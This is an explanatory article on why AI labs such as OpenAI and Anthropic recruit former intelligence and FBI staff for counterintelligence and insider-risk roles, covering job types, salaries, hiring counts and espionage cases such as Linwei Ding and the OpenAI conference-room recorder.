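# Former intelligence, FBI and defence security staff in AI lab security, counterintelligence and insider-risk jobs

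## What do counterintelligence and insider-risk teams at AI labs do?

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's Superintelligence Lab. In recent years several of them have set up teams to keep foreign governments, rivals and dishonest staff from taking their technology, and have recruited for those teams from US intelligence agencies and the FBI. The teams' work is known by two terms from government, counterintelligence and insider risk. Counterintelligence means finding and stopping spying by foreign intelligence services. Insider risk means the chance that someone with legitimate access causes harm, whether deliberately, under pressure or by mistake. The two overlap, since a foreign service seeking a lab's secrets will often look for a person who already has access to them. But each problem can also arise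 without the other, as when an engineer leaves a laptop on a train or a foreign service taps an executive's phone.

### What a thief could take

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but running a copy takes only the weights, suitable chips and fairly standard software. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, point out that whoever holds the weights can use and adapt the model at once, with no research of their own. To steal them, a thief needs a way into the servers that store them, through a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee with the right permissions, and must then move a very large file out unnoticed. The lab can limit the number of copies and monitor where they are stored.

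Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to build or train better models. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training, or make the finished model cheaper to run. These insights are very valuable. According to an estimate in the RAND report, better algorithms meant that the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

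A single insight, such as a training recipe, may exist as code on several laptops, in a design document, in a company chat thread and in the memories of a dozen people. Some recipes run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorize. Others fit into a few sentences, and a recipe's importance doesn't predict its length. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

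The value of a stolen insight depends on who steals it. A training recipe may be worth more than any one model to a well-equipped rival, but it is of little direct use to a thief without chips, data and engineers, who could still sell it. The RAND report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A spy who obtained the method before publication would not have had a working model, but the spy's employers could have improved every model they trained from then on.

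Strategic information is everything else that a rival or a government would like to know early, such as launch dates, unreleased products, chip orders, negotiating positions and what the company is telling officials in Washington. Much of it goes out of date quickly, and no one needs a machine-learning degree to steal or use it. Executives, lawyers and government-relations staff hold this information and discuss it in meetings, so thieves can get it through microphones, phones and friendships. In autumn 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a conference room, as Ma reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026).

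Weights therefore look like a problem for computer specialists, while the other two assets look much more like a problem of people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, and the human ones would be familiar to any intelligence officer: bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a candidate in a job, targeting former employees, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation. The experts at their May 2025 workshop, about twenty people, ranked this human category as the highest priority. Their ranking is a judgement, not a count of thefts, but the reasoning holds up because a lab can restrict access to a server far more easily than it can control what people say in conversation.

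### Five jobs under one name

The labs recruit for five kinds of security work, though Ma groups their recent security hiring together as counterintelligence. Ma includes an opening at Anthropic for a threat-intelligence engineer, a job that deals mainly with hackers outside the company.

Cybersecurity staff monitor servers, laptops, accounts and the traffic between them. They write rules that flag suspicious activity and review the resulting alerts. When an intruder gets in, they shut off the access and trace what the intruder reached. OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead* is one such job. Their closest counterparts in government are the NSA and military specialists who defend official networks.

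Corporate security staff protect people and buildings. They manage badges, the visitor desk and guards, and look after executives who travel. OpenAI's *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* might spend a morning assessing whether someone who sent a threatening message is serious and able to act on it, and an afternoon assessing the risks of a public event. Most of this work would be familiar to a Secret Service agent. It usually has little to do with espionage, but the same department controls who can enter meeting rooms, where an intruder could hide a microphone.

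Threat intelligence analysts study particular adversaries outside the lab, mostly hacking groups and often state-backed ones, to learn how they work and what they will try next. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, a job advertisement, describes the daily work as piecing together the company's own records, public sources and vendor data, then using the findings to improve detection and write reports for executives. An analyst who tracked one foreign hacking group for years at the NSA or the CIA has done much the same work. OpenAI has a separate team, advertised in its *Technical Abuse Investigator* post, that looks for customers who misuse its products. The two teams' work overlaps because the threat investigators also pursue hackers who use OpenAI's models in their attacks.

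Insider-risk staff investigate possible threats from people the company has already let in. They use data from three kinds of software. A SIEM system collects security logs from across the company in one place. Data-loss prevention (DLP) tools flag sensitive files as they leave the company. Behaviour analytics (UEBA) flags activity that is unusual for a given person or device. The duties in Anthropic's advertisement for an *Insider Risk Investigator* include sorting alerts, analysing logs and conducting "sensitive interviews" of employees, in close contact with the legal, human resources and IT departments. Anthropic asks for three to five years' experience of investigative interviewing, which few computer specialists have. The government equivalent is the insider-threat office that US agencies with classified networks must run or, with less technology, a police force's internal affairs unit.

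OpenAI has a separate cybersecurity post for engineers who do part of this work. The *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* writes and tunes the rules for detecting threats from colleagues, and passes evidence to HR, Legal and the investigators.

Counterintelligence staff try to work out what a foreign intelligence service wants from the company, whom it would approach, and whether it has already done so. Labs seldom advertise this as a separate job. They list it as desirable experience for other posts, so the daily work is harder to document, but most of it can be inferred from the task: briefing staff before trips, talking to them when they return, looking into new contacts whose employers have no apparent history, and keeping in touch with the FBI. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says that an approach rarely opens with a request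 for secrets. It may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. The warning signs are a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep the relationship quiet. Former FBI counterintelligence agents have the closest background, though they can't get court orders as company employees.

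One person may do several of these jobs. OpenAI wants its *Senior Global Security Investigator* to run cases lasting many months across "cyber, physical, and human domains". Its *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*, who protects unreleased products and confidential hardware, works with evidence that includes badge records, device logs, visitor lists and shipping data. Because this work spans several fields, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends a mixed team. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*, the team would include analysts, HR, lawyers, and information and physical security staff, with police, outside investigators and mental-health professionals on call.

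### Who the insiders are

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, which includes contractors, repair technicians and former researchers. CISA sorts insiders mainly by intent. For a lab worried about foreign states, it is more useful to sort them by why they would do harm and who would benefit, which gives four kinds.

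A recruited spy knowingly works for a foreign intelligence service, motivated by money, belief, flattery or resentment. CISA would class this as a "collusive" threat, in which an insider cooperates with someone outside the organization.

A coerced employee does the same things unwillingly. A foreign service may threaten relatives who still live within its reach, or threaten to expose something the employee has hidden. Such an employee doesn't fit well into CISA's division between intentional and unintentional acts, because they know what is happening but don't want to take part. Labs expect to face this problem. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 stock-market filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, as Constantin reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

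The thief acts for personal gain, by selling files or taking them to a new employer or start-up. Grievances also play a part; CISA mentions missed promotions and bonuses. The weeks around a departure deserve particular attention. CISA added material on employees who leave on bad terms when it revised its guide for companies in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

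Careless workers do not intend harm. CISA distinguishes negligence, such as holding a secure door open for a stranger or ignoring software updates, from accidents, such as sending a document to the wrong address. Elicitation also belongs in this category, at least at first, because a researcher who explains too much to a friendly stranger at a conference has not stolen anything.

These four people can look identical in the logs. INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats*, a paper from a US intelligence industry association, puts espionage and intellectual property theft in a single category. US criminal law separates them: the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 has one offence for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government and another, with a lower maximum sentence, for stealing them for anyone else's commercial benefit. The company's response should also differ, because a coerced employee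 needs protection and a careless one needs training. If a lab treats either as a spy, the rest of its staff will learn not to report anything.

A fifth threat is the applicant with a false identity, who may want the salary, the access or both. Anthropic wrote in the same filing that it has been, and expects to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", Constantin reports. Monitoring staff comes too late to keep such a person out, so the company must depend on recruiters and on vetting, the checks it makes on identity, history and ties before or during employment.

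### An invented case

This case and the lab in it are fictional. Marta Kell, an engineer who prepares training data, downloads 340 internal documents to her work laptop one Sunday evening.

The download triggers a DLP alert, which an insider-risk investigator opens on Monday. Most such alerts have ordinary explanations, such as an employee changing teams or wanting something to read on a long flight. The investigator can't yet tell whether Kell is one of the four kinds of insider, or which one.

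The investigator next checks the access logs. Kell normally opens about twenty documents a week, nearly all of them about cleaning data. Sixty of the documents she opened on Sunday describe another group's training method, which she has no evident need for. She had permission to open them, so no system stopped her. Six were then copied to a personal cloud account. She has not accessed the model weights. Before going further, the investigator asks the lab's lawyers what the company may examine, and they agree to her work laptop and work accounts but not her private phone. Her work calendar shows two calls with a consulting firm, and the investigator's colleague in threat intelligence finds that the firm's website is six weeks old.

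The interview is on Wednesday, with someone from HR in the room. The investigator starts with ordinary questions about Kell's projects and brings up the files late. Kell says she met a consultant at a conference in the spring, and he paid her $2,000 for a phone call about how AI companies hire. He then asked for a written overview of training methods. Last week he mentioned her brother's export business abroad, and how easily an official could hold up its licence. Kell says she has sent nothing, which the investigator cannot confirm from the company's records. What she said on the phone may have mattered most, and there is no log of it.

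That afternoon the head of security, a lawyer and an HR manager cut off Kell's access, collect her laptop and badge, put her on paid leave and preserve the records in a form that a court would accept. They disagree about whether to dismiss her. Other people have lost their jobs for breaking the same rule, and HR wants equal treatment. But dismissal would not remove what she knows, and it would leave her short of money while the consultant is still calling. The lawyer also worries that the lab may not have guarded the sixty documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets, since an engineer on another team could open them.

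On Thursday the lawyer calls the FBI. The lab cannot find out who employs the consultant because it cannot demand his bank or phone records and has no right to see what the intelligence agencies may already hold on him. The FBI can seek both. It can also ask the lab to do nothing visible for a while so that the consultant suspects nothing, but the lab sent Kell home the day before, which may have alerted him. The agents copy the logs and arrange to speak to Kell. They do not have to tell the lab what they find.

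## Which former officials have the labs hired, and for what jobs?

Most of the former officials the labs have publicly named are directors or advisers and do none of the investigating. The investigators, who read logs and interview colleagues, are almost all anonymous. Outsiders know about them only from a few unnamed sources, a count of new hires and job advertisements.

### Directors and advisers

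Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. From 2018 until that February, he had run the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber warfare force. OpenAI wanted his help against "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). He also joined the board's new safety and security committee, which advises the other directors on major decisions in both areas.

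OpenAI probably appointed Nakasone only partly to protect its secrets. It was rebuilding its board after the previous directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and he returned within days. The new committee also replaced a safety team that OpenAI had disbanded after several of its leaders quit. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* reported that the company also expected Nakasone to help it understand how AI could detect cyberattacks faster, which is useful to any defender and not specific to protecting OpenAI's own weights. A director can question the head of security and argue for a bigger budget, but he doesn't run investigations.

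Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025. Its members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA; Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA; and Roy Blunt, a former senator. Luber's background is the closest to a lab's needs, because his part of the NSA defends networks. Blunt's presence suggests that the council is also meant to help Anthropic deal with the federal government. Neither Ma nor Constantin reports that the council has any authority over the company's internal security.

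### Security executives

Aristedes Mahairas spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and has been OpenAI's global head of corporate security since August 2025, Constantin writes. Of the former officials named so far, he is the only one who manages a lab's day-to-day security.

It is unclear how much of the counterintelligence work Mahairas controls, since corporate security mostly protects people and buildings. OpenAI's first advertisement for an insider-risk investigator placed the job in the corporate security department. By May 2024 OpenAI had rewritten the advertisement to describe the general Security team, and its 2026 advertisements for investigators use the same description. Mahairas may oversee those investigators, or he may only share cases with them.

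Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, joined in October 2024 from Palantir, which works closely with intelligence agencies and sells data-analysis software to them, the military and other customers. He had spent more than ten years in senior security posts there, including over six as security chief. SecurityWeek mentions no government job in his career. At OpenAI he joined Matt Knight, who was already head of security.

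In 2026 OpenAI chose a senior product executive, rather than a former official, to lead its biggest internal security project. Thibault Sottiaux recently took charge of securing the company's internal systems, and in August he moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work, according to unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The project consists largely of rebuilding software, so former spies would be of limited use on it.

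### Investigators and analysts

The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. According to Constantin's summary, the newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. The summary includes no names or numbers, and no job titles for the OpenAI hires.

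We can't infer much from that, because the CIA employs many kinds of people. A case officer, who recruits foreigners to hand over secrets, would recognise an attempt to recruit a researcher in the same way. But the agency also employs analysts, software engineers, lawyers and guards, whom a lab could want for reasons that have little to do with catching spies. The Anthropic report is more informative because it gives the purpose of the hiring.

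### Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft

Meta's best-publicised security recruits of 2026 are academics and entrepreneurs. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, who founded the start-up Virtue AI, had joined Meta's Superintelligence Lab with other members of their team. They specialise in the security of AI systems themselves, and Meta wanted them mainly for its work on AI agents. Expertise in attacks on AI agents doesn't necessarily make someone good at spotting a colleague under pressure from a foreign intelligence service.

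The autumn 2026 coverage of the labs' recruitment names no former intelligence or FBI officer in a security job at Google DeepMind, xAI or Microsoft. Early in the year, xAI was advertising ordinary detection jobs, including a senior security analyst at $140,000 to $180,000. Google and Microsoft have had large security departments for many years, and former officials who protect their AI work may well work in those departments and so not be described as AI hires.

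### Counting the hires

The only figures come from Reuters, which published them on 12 November 2026 using data from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks other companies' workforces. By that count, which Ma repeats, Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to that point. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Nvidia, an AI chipmaker rather than a lab, hired 16 in 2026.

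Revelio counted jobs, and a job title doesn't show where its holder worked before. The count would include a former bank fraud investigator if Anthropic hired them to investigate insiders, but not an NSA veteran who joined as an ordinary software engineer. The share of the 33 who came from government is therefore unknown.

Revelio's published totals don't show which borderline jobs it included. OpenAI's "Intelligence and Investigations" team, for example, pursues misuse of the company's products, though its name suggests counterintelligence. OpenAI also employs people to manage security clearances, the government's permissions to see classified information, so that its staff can work for government customers. These employees may well be former officials, but they do little to stop a foreign state from stealing a model.

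The new count will miss some people entirely. *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent*, by the Georgetown research centre CSET, used Revelio data drawn from positions listed on LinkedIn. If the new count also relies on LinkedIn, it depends on what people choose to write about themselves, and former intelligence officers have more reason than most to write little.

These problems were presumably about as bad in 2024 as in 2026, so they affect the size of the totals more than the trend. The labs are almost certainly hiring more people for this work, but they were also hiring more people of every kind, so part of the rise may reflect their overall growth. The totals also include arrivals but not departures. In 2025, for example, OpenAI dismissed members of the team that one would expect such a count to cover.

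### OpenAI's investigators, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI was advertising for an insider-risk investigator by mid-January 2024, according to *OpenAI Hiring Detective to Find Who’s Leaking Its Precious Info*, a news story reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. OpenAI wrote that it was creating the job "as a part of our commitment to the White House", apparently referring to the voluntary pledges that leading AI companies made in July 2023, which included safeguards against insider threats. It asked for three years' experience in insider-threat analysis, cybersecurity or a related field. The investigator would look for unusual activity in the company's data, help set up controls against data loss, train staff and work with the legal and HR departments. Nothing in the advertisement concerned foreign governments, interviews or security clearances.

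Around the turn of 2025, OpenAI raised the requirement to five years. Its March advertisement, *Technical Insider Risk Investigator* (2025), kept much of the old description but put more stress on the technical side. By July it was also looking for a Senior Global Security Investigator.

In the February 2026 version of that advertisement, OpenAI asked for eight years of investigative experience and listed counterintelligence first among the fields where a candidate might have gained it. The work now included interviewing the subjects of investigations, examining hardware and suppliers, and dealing with the police or FBI when necessary. Candidates needed "deep specialization in geopolitical threat domains", which means knowing how particular foreign states operate. They also had to be able to write complex database queries themselves, and few people can do both.

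OpenAI asked for an active US security clearance or "willingness and eligibility to obtain one". Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on Silicon Valley's search for people to catch moles, treats the clearance as compulsory, but someone who had never held one could apply. The eligibility requirement still restricts who can be hired, because the government gives clearances almost exclusively to US citizens.

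The newer investigator covers outside attackers and suppliers as well as staff, so the increase from three years to eight overstates how far OpenAI raised its standards for any one post. But the emphasis did change, from monitoring data in 2024 to running long investigations involving a foreign state two years later.

The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI had fired some members of its insider-risk team, and OpenAI confirmed it, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI said it faced a wider range of threats as it grew and had to change the team to match. Zafar does not report how many people were fired, exactly when, or whether any of them had worked in government.

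OpenAI's explanation fits the advertisements well enough, since a company that decides it needs investigators with more experience of foreign intelligence services might let go of people it hired for a narrower job. A reorganisation after a quarrel, or cost-cutting, could also explain the departures, and there isn't enough public information to tell which it was. The people who left knew how OpenAI watches its staff and where it does not, which a foreign intelligence service would like to know.

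All of this happened before the scandals that the press now connects with the hiring, so the scandals can't have started it, though they may have sped it up. OpenAI was advertising the senior post more than a year before the listening-device case of autumn 2026, and Mahairas had been in his job for over a year by then.

### Anthropic's two roles

Anthropic splits the work between an investigator who looks at its own staff and an engineer who follows attackers outside.

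In September 2025, Anthropic described the first of these jobs as protecting its "IP and trade secrets". The recruit would help build the company's security capabilities "from the ground up", particularly in hardware forensics, which means recovering evidence from phones, computers and other devices. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* has a broader job, protecting the company's people, data and infrastructure. The role also covers threats from outsiders who target employees, so investigators who read employees' logs may also protect those employees.

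For this version of the job, Anthropic wants at least eight years in insider risk, corporate investigations or a related field, and interviewing experience. Experience in "government, defense, or high-security environments" is last in the list of optional advantages, below a certificate in fraud examination. Anthropic offers to sponsor visas where it can and does not mention a clearance, so the stated requirements would allow a fraud investigator from a London bank to apply.

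Anthropic's *Security Engineer* advertisement for threat intelligence describes the outward-facing job. The engineer tracks attackers and takes apart their malicious software. Anthropic asks for five years' experience and detailed knowledge of particular state-backed or criminal groups. It wants someone who already exchanges information with contacts in the field, and the job includes building relationships with other companies and with government. Former NSA staff would have an obvious advantage in meeting these requirements. But Anthropic is just as clear that it wants a strong programmer who can build tools without help, and many people who track state hackers learned to do it at private security companies.

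This team is young too. In January 2026 Anthropic was still looking for a principal threat intelligence lead to build "foundational" capabilities against state attackers. Its increase from 14 hires to 33 looks less surprising given how little it started with.

The sites that advertise these jobs are weak evidence about the candidates. In May 2026, a job board for public employees listed the post of senior investigator at OpenAI. In August, the website of Effective Altruism, a movement whose members often work on the dangers of AI, listed Anthropic's insider-risk job under "AI safety & policy". Job boards copy from one another, so the companies may not have chosen these sites.

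### What the labs pay for

Ma reports that most salaries for the jobs in the Revelio count are between $200,000 and $500,000. The advertised salaries below show which skills the labs pay the most for. They are base pay, and OpenAI also gives shares in the company.

| Job | Experience | Government background | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Insider Risk Investigator (early 2024) | 3 years | Not mentioned | $225,000–$275,000 |
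| OpenAI, Senior Global Security Investigator (2026) | 8 years | Clearance, or eligibility for one | $230,400–$500,000 |
| OpenAI, Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator | 8 years | Useful, one of several accepted | $288,000–$425,000 |
| OpenAI, Security Engineer, Insider Threat | 5 years | Not mentioned | $266,000–$385,000 |
| Anthropic, Insider Risk Investigator | 8 years | Optional advantage | $245,000–$305,000 |
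| Anthropic, Security Engineer, Threat Intel | 5 years | Not mentioned | $320,000–$405,000 |

At Anthropic, the minimum pay for a threat-intelligence engineer is higher than the maximum for an investigator, although the investigator job requires three more years' experience. At OpenAI, the top of the pay range for investigators has nearly doubled since 2024, while the bottom has barely changed. (Huxiu gives a lower minimum for 2024, $140,000.) A range that wide usually means the company would accept a competent investigator but hopes to hire an exceptional one.

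The labs pay high salaries for investigative judgement and programming skill, and a former official with neither can expect a much lower offer. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, a job in the team that supports classified work for government customers, pays $126,000 to $175,000. The specialist processes forms, briefings and visit requests for other people's clearances. OpenAI wants candidates who already hold Top Secret eligibility and have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category for secrets about intelligence sources and methods. No job in the table has a stricter clearance requirement, and all of them pay more.

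Some of this experience, such as having worked against a particular foreign service, can be gained only in intelligence and law enforcement, but people can gain the rest elsewhere. Stuckey's career was at Palantir, Meta bought its expertise from a start-up, and both of Anthropic's current roles are open to people who have never worked for a government. Huxiu is therefore only partly right to argue that the experience is unavailable outside intelligence and law enforcement, and that the labs have to recruit there and pay accordingly.

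### Why officials leave, and why labs want them

Higher pay is the simplest explanation for the departures. The standard federal pay scale ends a little below $200,000 a year, roughly where Revelio's pay range for the AI companies begins. An experienced officer can therefore double their pay by moving, excluding any shares.

Retirement rules also make experienced staff available to the labs. FBI agents can retire at 50 after 20 years' service and generally have to leave by 57, so the bureau regularly loses experienced investigators who have a pension and a decade or more of working life ahead. A career as long as Mahairas's is a full one by FBI standards. Nakasone had also retired before he joined OpenAI. The supply of candidates grew in 2025, when the Trump administration offered CIA staff and other federal employees pay to resign early and planned further cuts at the intelligence agencies.

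Suitable candidates may be scarce. "Demand outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience," says Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent whom Ma quotes. Falkenberg now runs a security consultancy and benefits if companies believe this, but the job advertisements partly support his claim. Many retired agents have spent eight years on counterintelligence cases, but far fewer can also write database queries and understand cloud systems. Those who can have offers from banks, defence contractors and other technology companies. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, is looking for an intelligence officer in Taiwan, for example.

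DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided. A company in that position has good reason to employ someone who knows which office to call and how to phrase a question so that an official is allowed to answer it. Former officials are still bound by secrecy obligations, so a lab that hires them gets their experience and contacts but has no right to what they learned from classified files.

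According to five people interviewed for the story AsiaOne carried, OpenAI staff also began warning the company's leaders about weak security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Its first known advertisement for an insider-risk investigator appeared more than a year after those early warnings.

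Foreign governments are recruiting from the same pool. Security Management, a magazine for the security profession, wrote in May 2025 that the United States believes China and other countries are exploiting online recruitment to acquire American expertise. These governments and the labs can both see a CV that a former officer posts online.

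## What espionage against AI companies is documented?

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury returned what the FBI called the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Seven months later the judge threw it out. No publicly known court finding that someone stole from an AI company for a foreign government now stands. Most documented cases are of other kinds: a theft for a planned start-up, an alleged bugging whose purpose the two sides dispute, a break-in by an apparently private hacker, and attempts to deceive people who work on AI.

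### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him. He pasted text and diagrams from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop and exported the notes, which got them past Google's monitoring. Prosecutors claimed he moved over 14,000 files in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

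The secrets concerned the hardware and software used to train models, and Ding took no model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A company with these pages would still have had to build the supercomputer and train a model on it.

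While still employed by Google, Ding became chief technology officer of the Chinese company RongShu and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google took more than a year to notice Ding's uploads. According to the indictment, its security staff spotted one in early December 2023, and Ding told them he had wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of that month, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. It also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

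Prosecutors relied mainly on Ding's own sales pitch to connect him with the Chinese state. He had cited national AI policy to investors. He had also applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, which rewards people for bringing expertise to China, and promised to help the country reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he intended to work with two state-controlled entities. His lawyers replied that he had kept notes to remember his work, and that many Silicon Valley engineers plan a start-up before they leave their employer. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone.

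The jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would benefit one. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria found insufficient evidence of either and acquitted him of the espionage counts. Chhabria upheld the trade secret convictions, though he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

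Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

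In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related partnerships. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage. But the sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of US trade secrets, so the government could use it without showing that Beijing was involved in this theft.

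The distinction matters less to Google than to the court, because if Ding had succeeded, a Chinese company would have had the designs whether or not any official had asked for them. It matters more to someone deciding whom to hire, because the evidence against Ding points to a dishonest employee with a business plan, and a fraud investigator would know what to look for.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

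On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded the recorder had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

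ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reported that OpenAI used its own AI models to help trace the device's origin, then took the matter to the FBI. On 5 October a hidden camera filmed a man looking behind the television. Prosecutors say he was Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no permission to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

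Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. By early December they had not publicly charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He entered no plea at his first court appearance.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, investigators have since alleged that he used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build a recorder that would run continuously, start when someone spoke and encrypt its memory card. In November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were recordings of conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", many about "what may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI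 Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. If those dates are right, the recording began weeks before 28 September, and the device behind the television can't have made all the recordings.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. If he did record the meetings, OpenAI would have lost strategic information and perhaps some algorithmic insights.

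The evidence of a Saudi connection comes mainly from the argument over bail. Prosecutors say a member of the royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan in 2025 and 2026 and wanted him to come home for a job on a new AI project. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" this person allegedly wrote in May, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Prosecutors also say he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October and that the Saudi government booked the family's flights. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail, whatever the amount. Judge Alex Tse compared the offer to a blank cheque and kept him in jail on 19 October.

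A government recruiting a talented engineer might have sent the same messages as one running a spy. In November, Alfozan's lawyers told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was unfinished. Both sides could be right, because a recording may contain a trade secret even if nobody can show what its maker intended to do with it.

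On 24 November Tse changed his mind about bail and released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order to stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. Alfozan had to put up half the money, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, with a hearing set for 3 December, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported. Alfozan's lawyer says he has obeyed every condition and won't flee. Jury selection begins on 20 January 2027.

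### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest work and took details of how the company designed its technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. The hacker had taken no customer data, and the executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but intelligence services also use private hackers, and the FBI could not check the executives' belief because OpenAI had not contacted it. No prosecutor has publicly charged anyone.

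Algorithmic insights are hard to protect because engineers discuss them with each other. OpenAI kept its models in a separate system, but the hacker still learned something useful by reading engineers' messages on the forum.

### Applicants, impostors and a stalking charge

Anthropic's warning to investors about applicants with false identities is the clearest public sign that someone has tried to enter a lab through recruitment. Companies list almost every imaginable risk in stock-market filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic wrote that this one had already happened. Constantin reports no number of applicants, no country and no case in which one got the job.

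North Korea runs the best-documented scheme of this kind elsewhere in the technology industry. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities and send their wages home, and some have also stolen data. In 2024 the American security company KnowBe4 hired one after four video interviews and a background check on a stolen identity. It noticed only when his new work laptop began loading malicious software. North Korean workers who apply to an AI lab could also be after the wages, which are higher there than almost anywhere else, rather than its models.

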